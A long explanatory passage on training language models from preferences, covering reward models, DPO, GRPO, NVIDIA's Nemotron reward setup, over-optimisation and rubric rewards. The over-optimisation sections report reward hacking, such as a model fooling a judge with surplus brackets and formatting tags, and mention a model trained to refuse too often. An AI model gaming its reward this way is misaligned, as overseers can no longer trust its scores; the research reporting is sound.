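The model's predictions also have to be consistent across pairs. If the warm letter beats the brief one with probability 0.69, and the brief one beats the frank one with the same probability, each score gap is 0.8 and the two add up to 1.6. The model must then predict that the warm letter beats the frank one with probability 0.83, regardless of how judges would compare that pair. It therefore can't represent a circular preference, in which judges prefer the warm letter to the brief one, the brief one to the frank one, and the frank one to the warm one.

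The basic loss doesn't depend on how strongly a judge preferred the winner. Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss by 1 if the judge called the winner "slightly better", by 2 for "better" and by 3 for "much better". A "much better" rating for the warm letter would therefore raise the loss from 0.37 to 1.11. They tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a widely used test in which a reward model picks the better of two answers to questions about chat, safety, mathematics and code. The model trained with the basic loss scored 91.5%, and the one trained with the multiplied loss scored 92.7%. A model trained only to predict the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%, so neither kind of data was clearly better. Training on the ratings first and then on the comparisons gave 93.7%.

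### Reward models that write before they score

The reward models in the last section's formulas are *scalar reward models*, meaning they output one number. Each is a language model with a small added layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a score. Scalar reward models are quick to run, but they produce no explanation of the score.

A *generative reward model* writes an assessment before giving its verdict, usually after seeing both answers. Writing an assessment doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train a model to write the judges' explanations before its verdict. It scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while a version that wrote only the verdict scored 90.0%.

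Later developers had more success with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for a good verdict without prescribing how to reach it. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a model released that December, describes this method in detail. NVIDIA started with Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, a large Chinese model that already reasoned in writing before it answered. The training data came from HelpSteer3, machine-generated examples about safety, and a public collection of users' choices between chatbots.

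The reward model reads the conversation and two answers, and writes about the strengths and weaknesses of each. It then gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and gives the pair a ranking score from 1 to 6. A ranking of 1 means that the first answer is far better, and 6 means that the second is. The reward for an assessment is

$$R = -\left(10F + |\hat{a} - a| + |\hat{b} - b| + |\hat{k} - k|\right)$$

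Here $a$ and $b$ are the two answers' helpfulness scores in the data, $k$ is their ranking in the data, and a hat marks the model's prediction of each. $F$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA set the weight on $F$ to 10, so a badly formatted output carries the same penalty as ten points of error. It gave errors in the ranking a weight of 1, the same as errors in each helpfulness score.

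Suppose the warm letter has a helpfulness score of 4 in the data, the brief letter has a 3, and the pair has a ranking of 2. If the model predicts 5, 3 and 3, it is off by one point on both the warm letter and the ranking, so its reward is −2. A perfect prediction gets 0. The model writes eight assessments of each pair and learns from them by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores each output against others for the same prompt. The engineers included every pair in both orders so that the model couldn't increase its reward by favouring one position.

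The helpfulness scores already imply an order, but the ranking recovers slight preferences that they miss. If both letters get a helpfulness score of 4 and the ranking is 2, NVIDIA's tiebreaker adds 1.5 to the first letter's score and subtracts 1.5 from the second's.

The formula rewards only accurate numbers, so an assessment with bad reasons can still earn full marks. Wang and colleagues compared several models' written assessments with human judges' comments and found that roughly 20% to 30% of correct verdicts came with flawed reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, broke human explanations into separate points and counted how many each model also made. The best models made only about 40% of them. The team then trained a reward model to match the human reasons as well as the verdicts. A language model trained with this reward model did 7% better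 on a test of creative writing. Both teams treat the human explanation as the standard, which is reasonable when one letter leaves out Martin's name. But on a matter of taste, a model could make a fair point that the human judge didn't mention.

### How well reward models judge taste

By 2025, the best reward models scored above 95% on RewardBench. But in many of its pairs, one response contains a mistake, such as a wrong sum or unsafe content, so a reward model that detects mistakes could score well even if it can't judge which of two acceptable responses is better.

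*Beyond Correctness* (2026), by researchers at ByteDance and the open research group M-A-P, tests this with WritingPreferenceBench, which they first released in October 2025. Two creative-writing teachers drafted tasks in 51 categories, from poems and short stories to eulogies and letters of apology. Twenty models wrote five answers to each task, and a filter removed about 15% of the answers for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the request. Eleven trained judges scored the rest from 0 (unusable) to 3 (creative work fit to publish). The team paired answers whose scores were at least a point apart, if two of three judges agreed on which was better and the lengths weren't too different. This left 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese.

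| Type of judge | Models tested | Average accuracy | Range across models and languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward models | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8% to 62.6% |
| Generative reward models | 3 | about 65% | 50.3% to 81.8% |
| General language models | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0% to 68.7% |

Random guessing would score 50%. We calculated the average for generative reward models from their six separate results. The 81.8% in the paper's summary is one model's result in English, and the same model scored 73.3% in Chinese.

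Reward models can score far lower on writing pairs than on ordinary benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar model, scored 93.8% on RewardBench but 51.2% on the Chinese writing pairs. It scored 46.8% on the English pairs, but its English results in every genre are almost identical to those of an unrelated model, so one of the two sets may be a copying error. Another scalar model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6% in English, which is far above chance with 1,200 pairs.

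The researchers conclude that judging taste may require written reasoning, but their results support this only weakly. The three generative models from the same project all reasoned before their verdicts, yet the two smaller ones, which were the same size, scored 81.8% and 56.8% in English. Strong general models that reasoned at length did no better than others, and OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1%. The paper also emphasizes swings between genres, such as one model's 18.2% on Chinese poetry. Almost every Chinese poetry score is a multiple of one eleventh, so that figure probably means two poems out of eleven.

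The length matching was also loose. Preferred texts in English averaged 1,450 words and rejected ones 840, although the medians were closer, at 962 and 792. A judge that always chose the longer text would probably have beaten chance.

Newer general models have improved little on these pairs. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on a sample of them. The judges included several models from 2026, though not the strongest ones released later that year, and their accuracy ranged from 51% to 64%. Reasoning first raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 61.6% to 63.9%, and GPT-5.2 scored 53%. Many verdicts depended on the order of the texts. When the two texts were swapped, GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent verdicts on 46% of pairs and Kimi-K2.6 on 11%.

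Reward models may still be able to learn taste. The scalar models in *Beyond Correctness* were trained mostly on chat, mathematics and code. On another creative-writing benchmark, *UniCreative* reports about 78% for the best scalar models and 80.7% for its own generative reward model, compared with 73.1% for the general model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The small difference between the two types of reward model suggests that training on judgements about writing matters more than having the model write out its reasoning.

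### When the more accurate judge is the worse teacher

Developers use reward models to train policies, and a reward model's accuracy at picking the better of two existing stories is only a proxy for how well it does that. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested whether more accurate reward models also train better policies in creative writing.

To measure story quality, the researchers fitted a 32-billion-parameter model to 21,000 pairs of human-written stories from Reddit, counting the story with more votes as the better one. On new pairs, the model picked the story with more votes 79% of the time. The researchers then used this *reference model* to label another set of stories, and trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its choices. They used supervised fine-tuning for judges that gave only a verdict and GRPO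 for judges that reasoned in writing first.

On a fixed set of human stories, judges that reasoned were more accurate at every size than judges that gave only a verdict. Each judge then trained a policy by repeatedly choosing between two of the policy's new stories, and the reference model rated the results. The verdict-only judges trained better policies in seven of eight matched settings. Their policies peaked an average of 126 points higher on the Elo scale, which is the Bradley-Terry model with different units. A 126-point lead means winning about 67% of comparisons. In five of the eight settings, the lead was larger than the uncertainty the team could estimate.

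Even among judges that reasoned, accuracy was a poor predictor of how good a policy the judge would train. One judge agreed with the reference model 79.2% of the time after 250 steps of training and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy. This is probably because a policy's stories change as it learns, and a judge that does well on Reddit stories may do badly on the new ones. The experiment doesn't show why reasoning would make this worse, and the judges that reasoned were also trained by a different method from those that didn't.

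Using a larger judge helped more dependably. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best judge that gave only a verdict was the largest, at 14 billion parameters, so it was worth using a judge bigger than the model it trained. Among judges that reasoned, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

All these ratings come from the reference model, and no person compared the policies' stories. The reference model gives verdicts without reasoning and belongs to the same Qwen3 family as the judges, so it may share the preferences of the judges that also give verdicts without reasoning. Raychev and colleagues had a different Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories, and it preferred the verdict-only side's story in 42, close to an even split. High ratings also didn't seem to mean good writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version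 of the verdict-only policy began with the same line, a repetition that a judge can't detect when it sees only two stories at a time.

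## Training the model on preferences

Training a policy on a judge's verdicts can move it far from the starting model, as happened with the model whose stories nearly all opened with the same line. Developers usually limit this by subtracting a penalty from the reward based on how far the policy has moved.

### The objective and its solution

For a prompt $x$, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

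$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The expectation is the average reward $r$ over the answers $y$ that the policy writes. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the policy as it stood after SFT. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

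The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is zero when the two assign the same probability to every answer, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference model rarely writes. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on answers like those in its training data, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

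Suppose that after SFT the model writes the frank letter to Anna with probability 0.5, the brief one with 0.3 and the warm one with 0.2, and that a reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. A policy that doesn't move earns an average of 0.7 and pays nothing. A policy that always writes the warm letter earns 2, but its divergence is $\ln(1/0.2) = 1.61$, so with $\beta = 1$ it is left with only 0.39. The best policy lies between these two, and there is an exact formula for it:

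$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. With $\beta = 1$, the products are 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48, and their sum is 2.79. The resulting policy has an expected reward of 1.35 and a KL penalty of 0.32, which leaves 1.03 after the penalty is subtracted.

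| Letter | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| Brief | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Warm | 0.2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

With $\beta = 0.25$, the warm letter gets about 97% of the probability. The frank letter loses probability because the lower $\beta$ weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model, not because anyone has judged it more harshly.

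The multiplication also means that an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, however high its reward. SFT therefore determines which answers preference training can make more likely.

A developer can't apply the formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every letter the model could write. The developer can either rearrange the formula to eliminate $Z(x)$ or approach the best policy gradually by reinforcement learning.

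### Deriving DPO

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, takes the first route. Taking logarithms of the solution and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

For the warm letter with $\beta = 1$, this is $\ln(0.53/0.2) + \ln 2.79 = 0.97 + 1.03 = 2$, which is the letter's reward. So a developer who knows the best policy can calculate the rewards from it, except for the term containing $Z(x)$.

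That term is the same for every answer to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. For the warm and brief letters, the difference is $0.97 - (-0.03) = 1$, as it should be.

The last step is to put this gap into the Bradley-Terry loss and replace the unknown best policy $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$. If $y_c$ is the answer the judge chose and $y_r$ the one the judge rejected, the DPO loss is

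$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the reward model's loss from the last section, with the change in the policy's probability in place of the score. The developer doesn't need a separate reward model and, with an existing set of pairs, doesn't have to generate answers during training.

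### What the pairs teach

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the loss on every pair is $\ln 2$, or 0.693. Suppose a judge chose the warm letter over the brief one and $\beta$ is 0.1. If training doubles the warm letter's probability and halves the brief letter's, the loss falls to 0.626. Rafailov and colleagues show that the update is larger for pairs the policy currently ranks in the wrong order, and report that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model's text to degenerate.

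The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two letters change relative to each other. It would also fall to 0.626 if the warm letter's probability halved and the brief letter's dropped to an eighth. The policy would then write the chosen letter less often, and the lost probability would go to letters that no judge had compared. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) describes this risk in a narrow task, adjusting sound settings through conversation. When $\beta$ was low, models trained with DPO failed to follow the required output format. Models trained with GRPO followed it every time, even with $\beta$ at zero, because they were penalised for each badly formatted answer.

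DPO can also turn a slight preference into a large change. When six judges in ten choose the warm letter, the best-fitting reward gap is only 0.41, as before. With $\beta = 0.1$, though, the model reaches that gap only when its ratio of warm letters to brief ones is 58 times the reference model's.

In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as existing reinforcement learning methods. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summary better than a human-written one about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for reinforcement learning. When people compared summaries from the two methods directly, they chose DPO's 58% of the time.

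### A practical case: DPO for writing at Bilibili

*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese video company Bilibili used DPO on a small chat model with 1.9 billion parameters. The team chose DPO for writing because an open-ended request rarely has one best answer, and pairs of answers let the model learn what makes one better than another instead of imitating a single target. In their experience, preference learning helps most on tasks where a judge can tell which answer is better but can't list what a right answer must contain.

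For writing, Bilibili took prompts from the SFT collection and had the model answer them. It scored the answers with its own reward model, which DPO doesn't require, and used the scores to decide which answer in each pair was better. For instructions such as length limits, people built and labelled the pairs by hand. The two methods produced more than 100,000 pairs in total. The model trained on them once, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of one millionth, a tenth of the rate for SFT.

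The team also wanted the model to refuse dangerous requests. For the chosen answer, they tried refusals written by people and refusals the SFT model wrote when a hidden instruction told it to. The team rejected the human refusals because the SFT model gave them very low probability. Training towards them made the model refuse too often and forget other things it had learned, which didn't happen with the SFT model's own refusals.

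This seems to conflict with GLM-5's use of human answers to improve style, but the two cases are quite different. In Bilibili's example, the human refusal is a stock apology that would fit any question, while the model's refusal mentions computer viruses, the subject of the request. A model that learns to favour the stock apology could easily start using it on harmless requests. Because the two refusals differ in both author and specificity, comparing them doesn't show which difference matters.

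On more than 300 test prompts, with responses scored out of 3, DPO raised the average for writing from 2.469 to 2.593 and lowered the average for factual knowledge from 2.218 to 2.123. The loss in knowledge is about three quarters the size of the gain in writing, although Li and colleagues call knowledge essentially unchanged. Neither difference is certain, because the prompts are split among five categories and the scores have no margins of error.

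### Reinforcement learning with a reward model

The second route is reinforcement learning on answers that the policy generates during training. When DPO appeared, the standard algorithm for this was *proximal policy optimization* (PPO). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) outlines PPO as updating the policy using the reward model's scores and a KL penalty for diverging from the reference model.

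PPO usually also trains a *value model*, which estimates the expected reward at each point in an answer. If an answer turns out better than the estimate, PPO makes its tokens more likely. It also *clips* each update, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability outside a narrow range around its old probability. This makes training steadier, but the developer has to run several large models at once, and the value model can be hard to train.

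GRPO replaces the value model's estimate with an average. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the *advantage* of answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for a negative one. If four letters score 3, 4, 4 and 5, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41.

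Four letters that score 3.9, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1 get the same advantages as four that score 3, 4, 4 and 5, because GRPO's formula divides by the spread of the scores. This can be a problem on a subjective task, where several letters may be equally good and the small differences between their scores may be noise. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of GRPO that leaves out the division.

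Some developers also leave out the KL penalty, especially when a program checks the answers. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, left it out for most of their reinforcement learning on an NVIDIA model. They used it for RLHF, with a weight of 0.03, to protect the model's other abilities.

### How NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano

*Nemotron 3 Nano* gives an unusually complete account of RLHF with a generative reward model. At each step, the policy generated 16 answers to each of 128 prompts. NVIDIA's reward model compares answers in pairs, and 16 answers make 120 pairs. Comparing every pair for all 128 prompts would have taken 15,360 written assessments per step from a model with 235 billion parameters.

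NVIDIA instead arranged the 16 answers in a circle and compared each only with the next, which takes 16 comparisons per prompt and 2,048 per step. Every answer appears in two comparisons, once in first position and once in second, so any bias the reward model has towards one position affects the rewards less. Each answer's reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores.

When two answers tie on helpfulness, NVIDIA's tiebreaker adds $3.5 - k$ points to the first and subtracts the same amount from the second, where $k$ is the ranking. If the warm and brief letters tie at 4 with a ranking of 3, the warm letter gets 4.5 and the brief one 3.5. If the warm letter scores 5 in its other comparison, its reward is the average of the two scores, 4.75.

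Because the rule applies only to ties, it can leave tied letters further apart than letters that were scored differently. With a ranking of 2, tied letters end up three points apart, while letters scored 5 and 4 stay one point apart.

The circle also makes an answer's reward depend on its two neighbours. Yang and colleagues used the same kind of reward model but went back to comparing all 120 pairs, to get a better training signal. They don't report how much difference this made.

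During training, the policy's output quickly grew longer. Most of the growth was in the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, which the reward model never receives. NVIDIA therefore doesn't consider this reward hacking, and compares it to a model spending more effort to earn a better score. But chat prompts seldom need long reasoning, so NVIDIA added a reward for brevity.

For each prompt, the response with the shortest reasoning gets a weight of 1, the one with the longest gets 0, and the rest fall in between. The team then subtracts the group's average weight from each weight, multiplies the result by 0.5, and adds it to the response's reward. For example, reasoning lengths of 100, 200 and 300 tokens would give weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, and change the rewards by +0.25, 0 and −0.25. The team does the same calculation separately for the length of the final answer. The response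 with the shortest reasoning and the one with the shortest final answer each also get a bonus of 0.5 if their original reward is in the top fifth of the group.

NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without any loss of accuracy, though this figure doesn't separate the reasoning from the text a user reads. The adjustment depends on relative length, so the shortest of 16 letters gets the full benefit even if it is only a few words shorter than the longest. It would therefore favour the brief version of Anna's letter, whichever version the judges preferred.

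### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model overrates some answers, and training tends to make those answers more common. Suppose 98% of the policy's letters are good and get a reward of 2, while the other 2% are mawkish but wrongly get a reward of 3. By the formula for the best policy, the share of mawkish letters rises to 5% with $\beta = 1$, 53% with $\beta = 0.25$ and 99.8% with $\beta = 0.1$. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) works through a similar case. The reward model looks reliable before training because the answers it overrates are so rare.

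Researchers call it *over-optimisation* when the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality levels off and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the classic measurements of this effect. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one.

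The gold score first rose and then fell. For *best-of-n*, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, the gain in gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. If $a$ were 1 and $b$ were 0.25, the gain would peak at $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 letters, and would be gone by $d = 4$. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with $\ln d$ in place of the $d$ inside the brackets.

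Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, and didn't produce a better gold score at the same distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warned that this could depend on their settings.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of data. In the paper's theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. Extra movement stops helping once $K$ passes about $\ln M$, so the useful amount of movement grows only slowly with more data. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going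 from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

The researchers' experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The results fitted this pattern well, though for the smallest reward model $\ln M$ without the square root fitted almost as well. The researchers selected or reweighted answers that a model had already written rather than training a policy, and no person judged the results.

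Ackermann and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen 2.5 on general instructions and found that safeguards matter. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and also judged the final answers against reference answers.

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, no safeguard | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
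| With a KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| With gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

*Gradient regularisation* penalises the policy when a small change in its parameters would change the reward sharply. The idea is that a narrow peak in the reward is often an error in the reward model, while real quality changes more gradually. The method gave the highest win rate at every size. Contrary to the 2022 finding, the KL penalty also helped, even though the team stopped each run early. GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences and judged the results, so the win rates in the table may not match human judgements.

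To show how bad over-optimisation can get, the same researchers used a model judge to mark school mathematics, where they could check the answers. Without a safeguard, a model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With a KL penalty it rose to 55.5%, and with gradient regularisation to 67.8%. A smaller model learned to fool the judge by adding surplus brackets and formatting tags. A developer training a model to write condolence letters would have no answer key, so they couldn't detect a similar fall in quality this way.

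DPO can also be over-optimized, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that its win rates also rise and then fall as the policy moves away from the reference model, and that correcting for length didn't solve the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern with written criteria. Developers can collect new judgements on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each round brings a smaller improvement.

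### DPO or online training?

DPO with ready-made pairs is *offline*, because the answers exist before training begins. GRPO trains the policy on answers it has just written, which makes it *online*. DPO can also run online if the developer keeps generating new pairs during training. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used online DPO to separate the effect of new answers from the effect of the loss.

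Training started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that had already been post-trained, and used 1,000 real chat prompts. A scalar reward model scored the answers. GRPO used the scores directly, while DPO paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. GPT-4o then judged the trained models on two sets of test prompts, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

| Training | New answers come from | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard score |
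|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.3% | 27.8 |
| DPO | the starting model | 38.3% | 38.2 |
| DPO | a copy updated every 10 steps | 59.4% | 43.0 |
| DPO | a copy updated every 5 steps | 60.7% | 49.8 |
| DPO | the current policy | 60.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | the current policy | 55.0% | 54.3 |

Training on newly generated answers made much more difference than the choice between DPO and GRPO. Online DPO scored higher on one test and GRPO on the other. Generating the answers with a copy of the policy updated every five steps worked about as well as using the current policy. New answers probably help because they contain the mistakes the model makes now, while offline pairs contain those of an earlier version.

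Offline DPO needs by far the fewest resources, because the developer collects the answers and judgements only once. In online training, generating the answers can take most of the time. In one of Ackermann and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, generating a batch took 7.4 seconds and the update took 0.06 seconds. Online DPO still needs new answers, but it uses less memory than GRPO because it updates the policy on only two answers per prompt instead of the whole group. Updating the copy of the policy that generates answers only every few steps saves more time, because many machines can then generate answers in parallel without waiting for the latest policy.

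Neither method is reliably stable. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training suddenly diverge, and had to adjust the optimiser to prevent it. On chat prompts, training was too unstable to use when the copy was updated only every 100 steps. With new answers, DPO and GRPO both tended to produce longer and longer text, because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. The team therefore chose the version of each model with the best length-adjusted score. Training on chat alone with online DPO also reduced the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 47.4% to 35.0%.

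Evidence on quality has shifted towards online training since 2023. Ackermann and colleagues compared offline DPO with GRPO on four models, using the Reddit summaries on which DPO had originally beaten PPO. GRPO did better on all four, by between 0.5 and 16 percentage points. However, a reward model judged the results, and summarisation is less subjective than creative writing because a summary can be checked against the original post. Yang and colleagues tested their model on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, where 160 steps of RLHF raised its score from 40.6 to 71.2, though it had already reached 68.6 by step 100.

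## Turning written criteria into a reward

With a rubric, the developer states in advance what a good answer should contain. A language model marks each answer against the rubric, and the marks become the reward for reinforcement learning. Choosing the better of two answers, by contrast, doesn't record the judge's reasons.

### From general principles to a rubric for each prompt

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trace this practice to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. People wrote a single list of principles for all tasks. A language model used those principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, producing examples for fine-tuning. It also chose the better of two answers according to a principle, producing data for preference learning.

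Principles that cover every task have to be general. "Be kind and honest" applies to Anna's letter, but a judge could apply it without looking for Martin's Sunday calls. Later methods therefore use a separate rubric for each prompt. A language model usually writes the rubrics, because experts would be too slow and expensive for thousands of prompts.

Mahmoud and colleagues give each criterion $k$ a weight $w_k$, which is positive for a wanted feature and negative for a fault. A model judge sets $g_k$ to 1 if the answer has that feature or fault, and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

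$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

An answer earns the weight of each wanted feature it includes and each fault it avoids. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1. A rubric for Anna's letter might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States that Anna's father has died | 5 |
| Mentions his Sunday calls | 3 |
| Offers to cover Anna's work | 2 |
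| Tells Anna how she ought to feel | −2 |

The brief letter states that he died, offers to cover her work and doesn't tell her how to feel, but it leaves out the calls. It earns 5 + 2 + 2 = 9 points out of 12, a reward of 0.75.

The warm letter mentions the calls but never states that Martin has died. A strict judge would give it 7 points out of 12, or 0.58. A lenient judge would infer the death from "He is at peace now" and give it full marks. So which letter scores higher under this rubric depends on how strictly the judge reads one criterion.

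### What rubrics added in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues tested rubric rewards on about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science. Each prompt came with a reference answer, and an OpenAI model turned that answer into a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

They tried two ways of combining the criteria. In *explicit* aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately and a formula adds up the weighted results. The weights are 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.8 for a pitfall to avoid. In *implicit* aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, weighs the criteria itself and gives one mark from 1 to 10. The main baseline was a judge that gave one overall mark without a rubric.

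In the version published at the conference ICLR in 2026, Gunjal and colleagues report that the best rubric method beat the overall mark by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. HealthBench consists of medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors, and GPQA-Diamond of hard multiple-choice science questions. Both gains are relative, not percentage points. The first version of the paper, from July 2025, gives a fuller set of HealthBench scores, on a scale where 1 is the maximum:

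| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| One overall mark, no rubric | 0.249 |
| The same general criteria for every prompt | 0.247 |
| A rubric for each prompt, explicit | 0.298 |
| A rubric for each prompt, implicit | 0.319 |
| One overall mark, with the reference answer in view | 0.316 |

General criteria did no better than having no rubric, which supports writing a separate rubric for each prompt. But a judge that saw the reference answer did almost as well as the best rubric, so much of the gain may come from the information in the reference answer rather than from dividing it into criteria. This matters for a condolence letter, where no reference answer determines what a good letter contains. HealthBench also marks answers with rubrics, which probably favours a model trained with rubrics.

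The weights themselves made little difference. In a separate test with implicit aggregation, removing them changed the score from 0.372 to 0.376.

### A policy that marks its own answers

In most of these methods, the judge and the policy are separate models. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek (2026) combined them in its DeepSeek-V4 models. For tasks that a program can't easily check, it replaced scalar reward models with the policy itself, which grades answers against the rubric. Reinforcement learning trains the policy both to answer and to grade.

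DeepSeek argues that the model's reasoning ability then carries over to its marking, so a small but varied set of human annotations is enough. It describes the resulting scores as highly robust but gives no figures for them. One plausible advantage is that the judge improves along with the policy. A possible drawback is that the two share the same blind spots. A model that tends to put prayers into every condolence letter may also give those letters high marks, and the human annotations would correct this only if they covered it.

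### Rubrics for writing

Medical and scientific answers contain facts that a judge can look for. *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics for a broader range of writing, including literature, advertising and business documents. To build each rubric, the language model Qwen3-32B proposed 15 to 20 qualities that mattered for the request, merged them into five to eight, and described what an answer needed to reach each scoring level. Without merging, two criteria could reward the same quality and give it double weight.

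The team also gave the writing model the rubric along with each request. The team fine-tuned the model on 15,000 requests, using the best of five answers that Qwen3-32B wrote to each, and then ran reinforcement learning on about 4,000 more requests. WritingBench uses a model to judge answers to 1,000 writing requests, with criteria for each request. On this benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.681 to 0.863 overall, and from 0.64 to 0.84 on literature and art. Its average score from four human experts also rose, from 0.546 to 0.708.

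The way the rubrics were built affected the score more than reinforcement learning did. After fine-tuning alone, the model scored 0.816 with rubrics built in three steps and 0.719 with rubrics that Qwen3-32B wrote in a single step, which was no better than the 0.725 it scored without any rubric. Reinforcement learning then added 0.047 with either kind of rubric.

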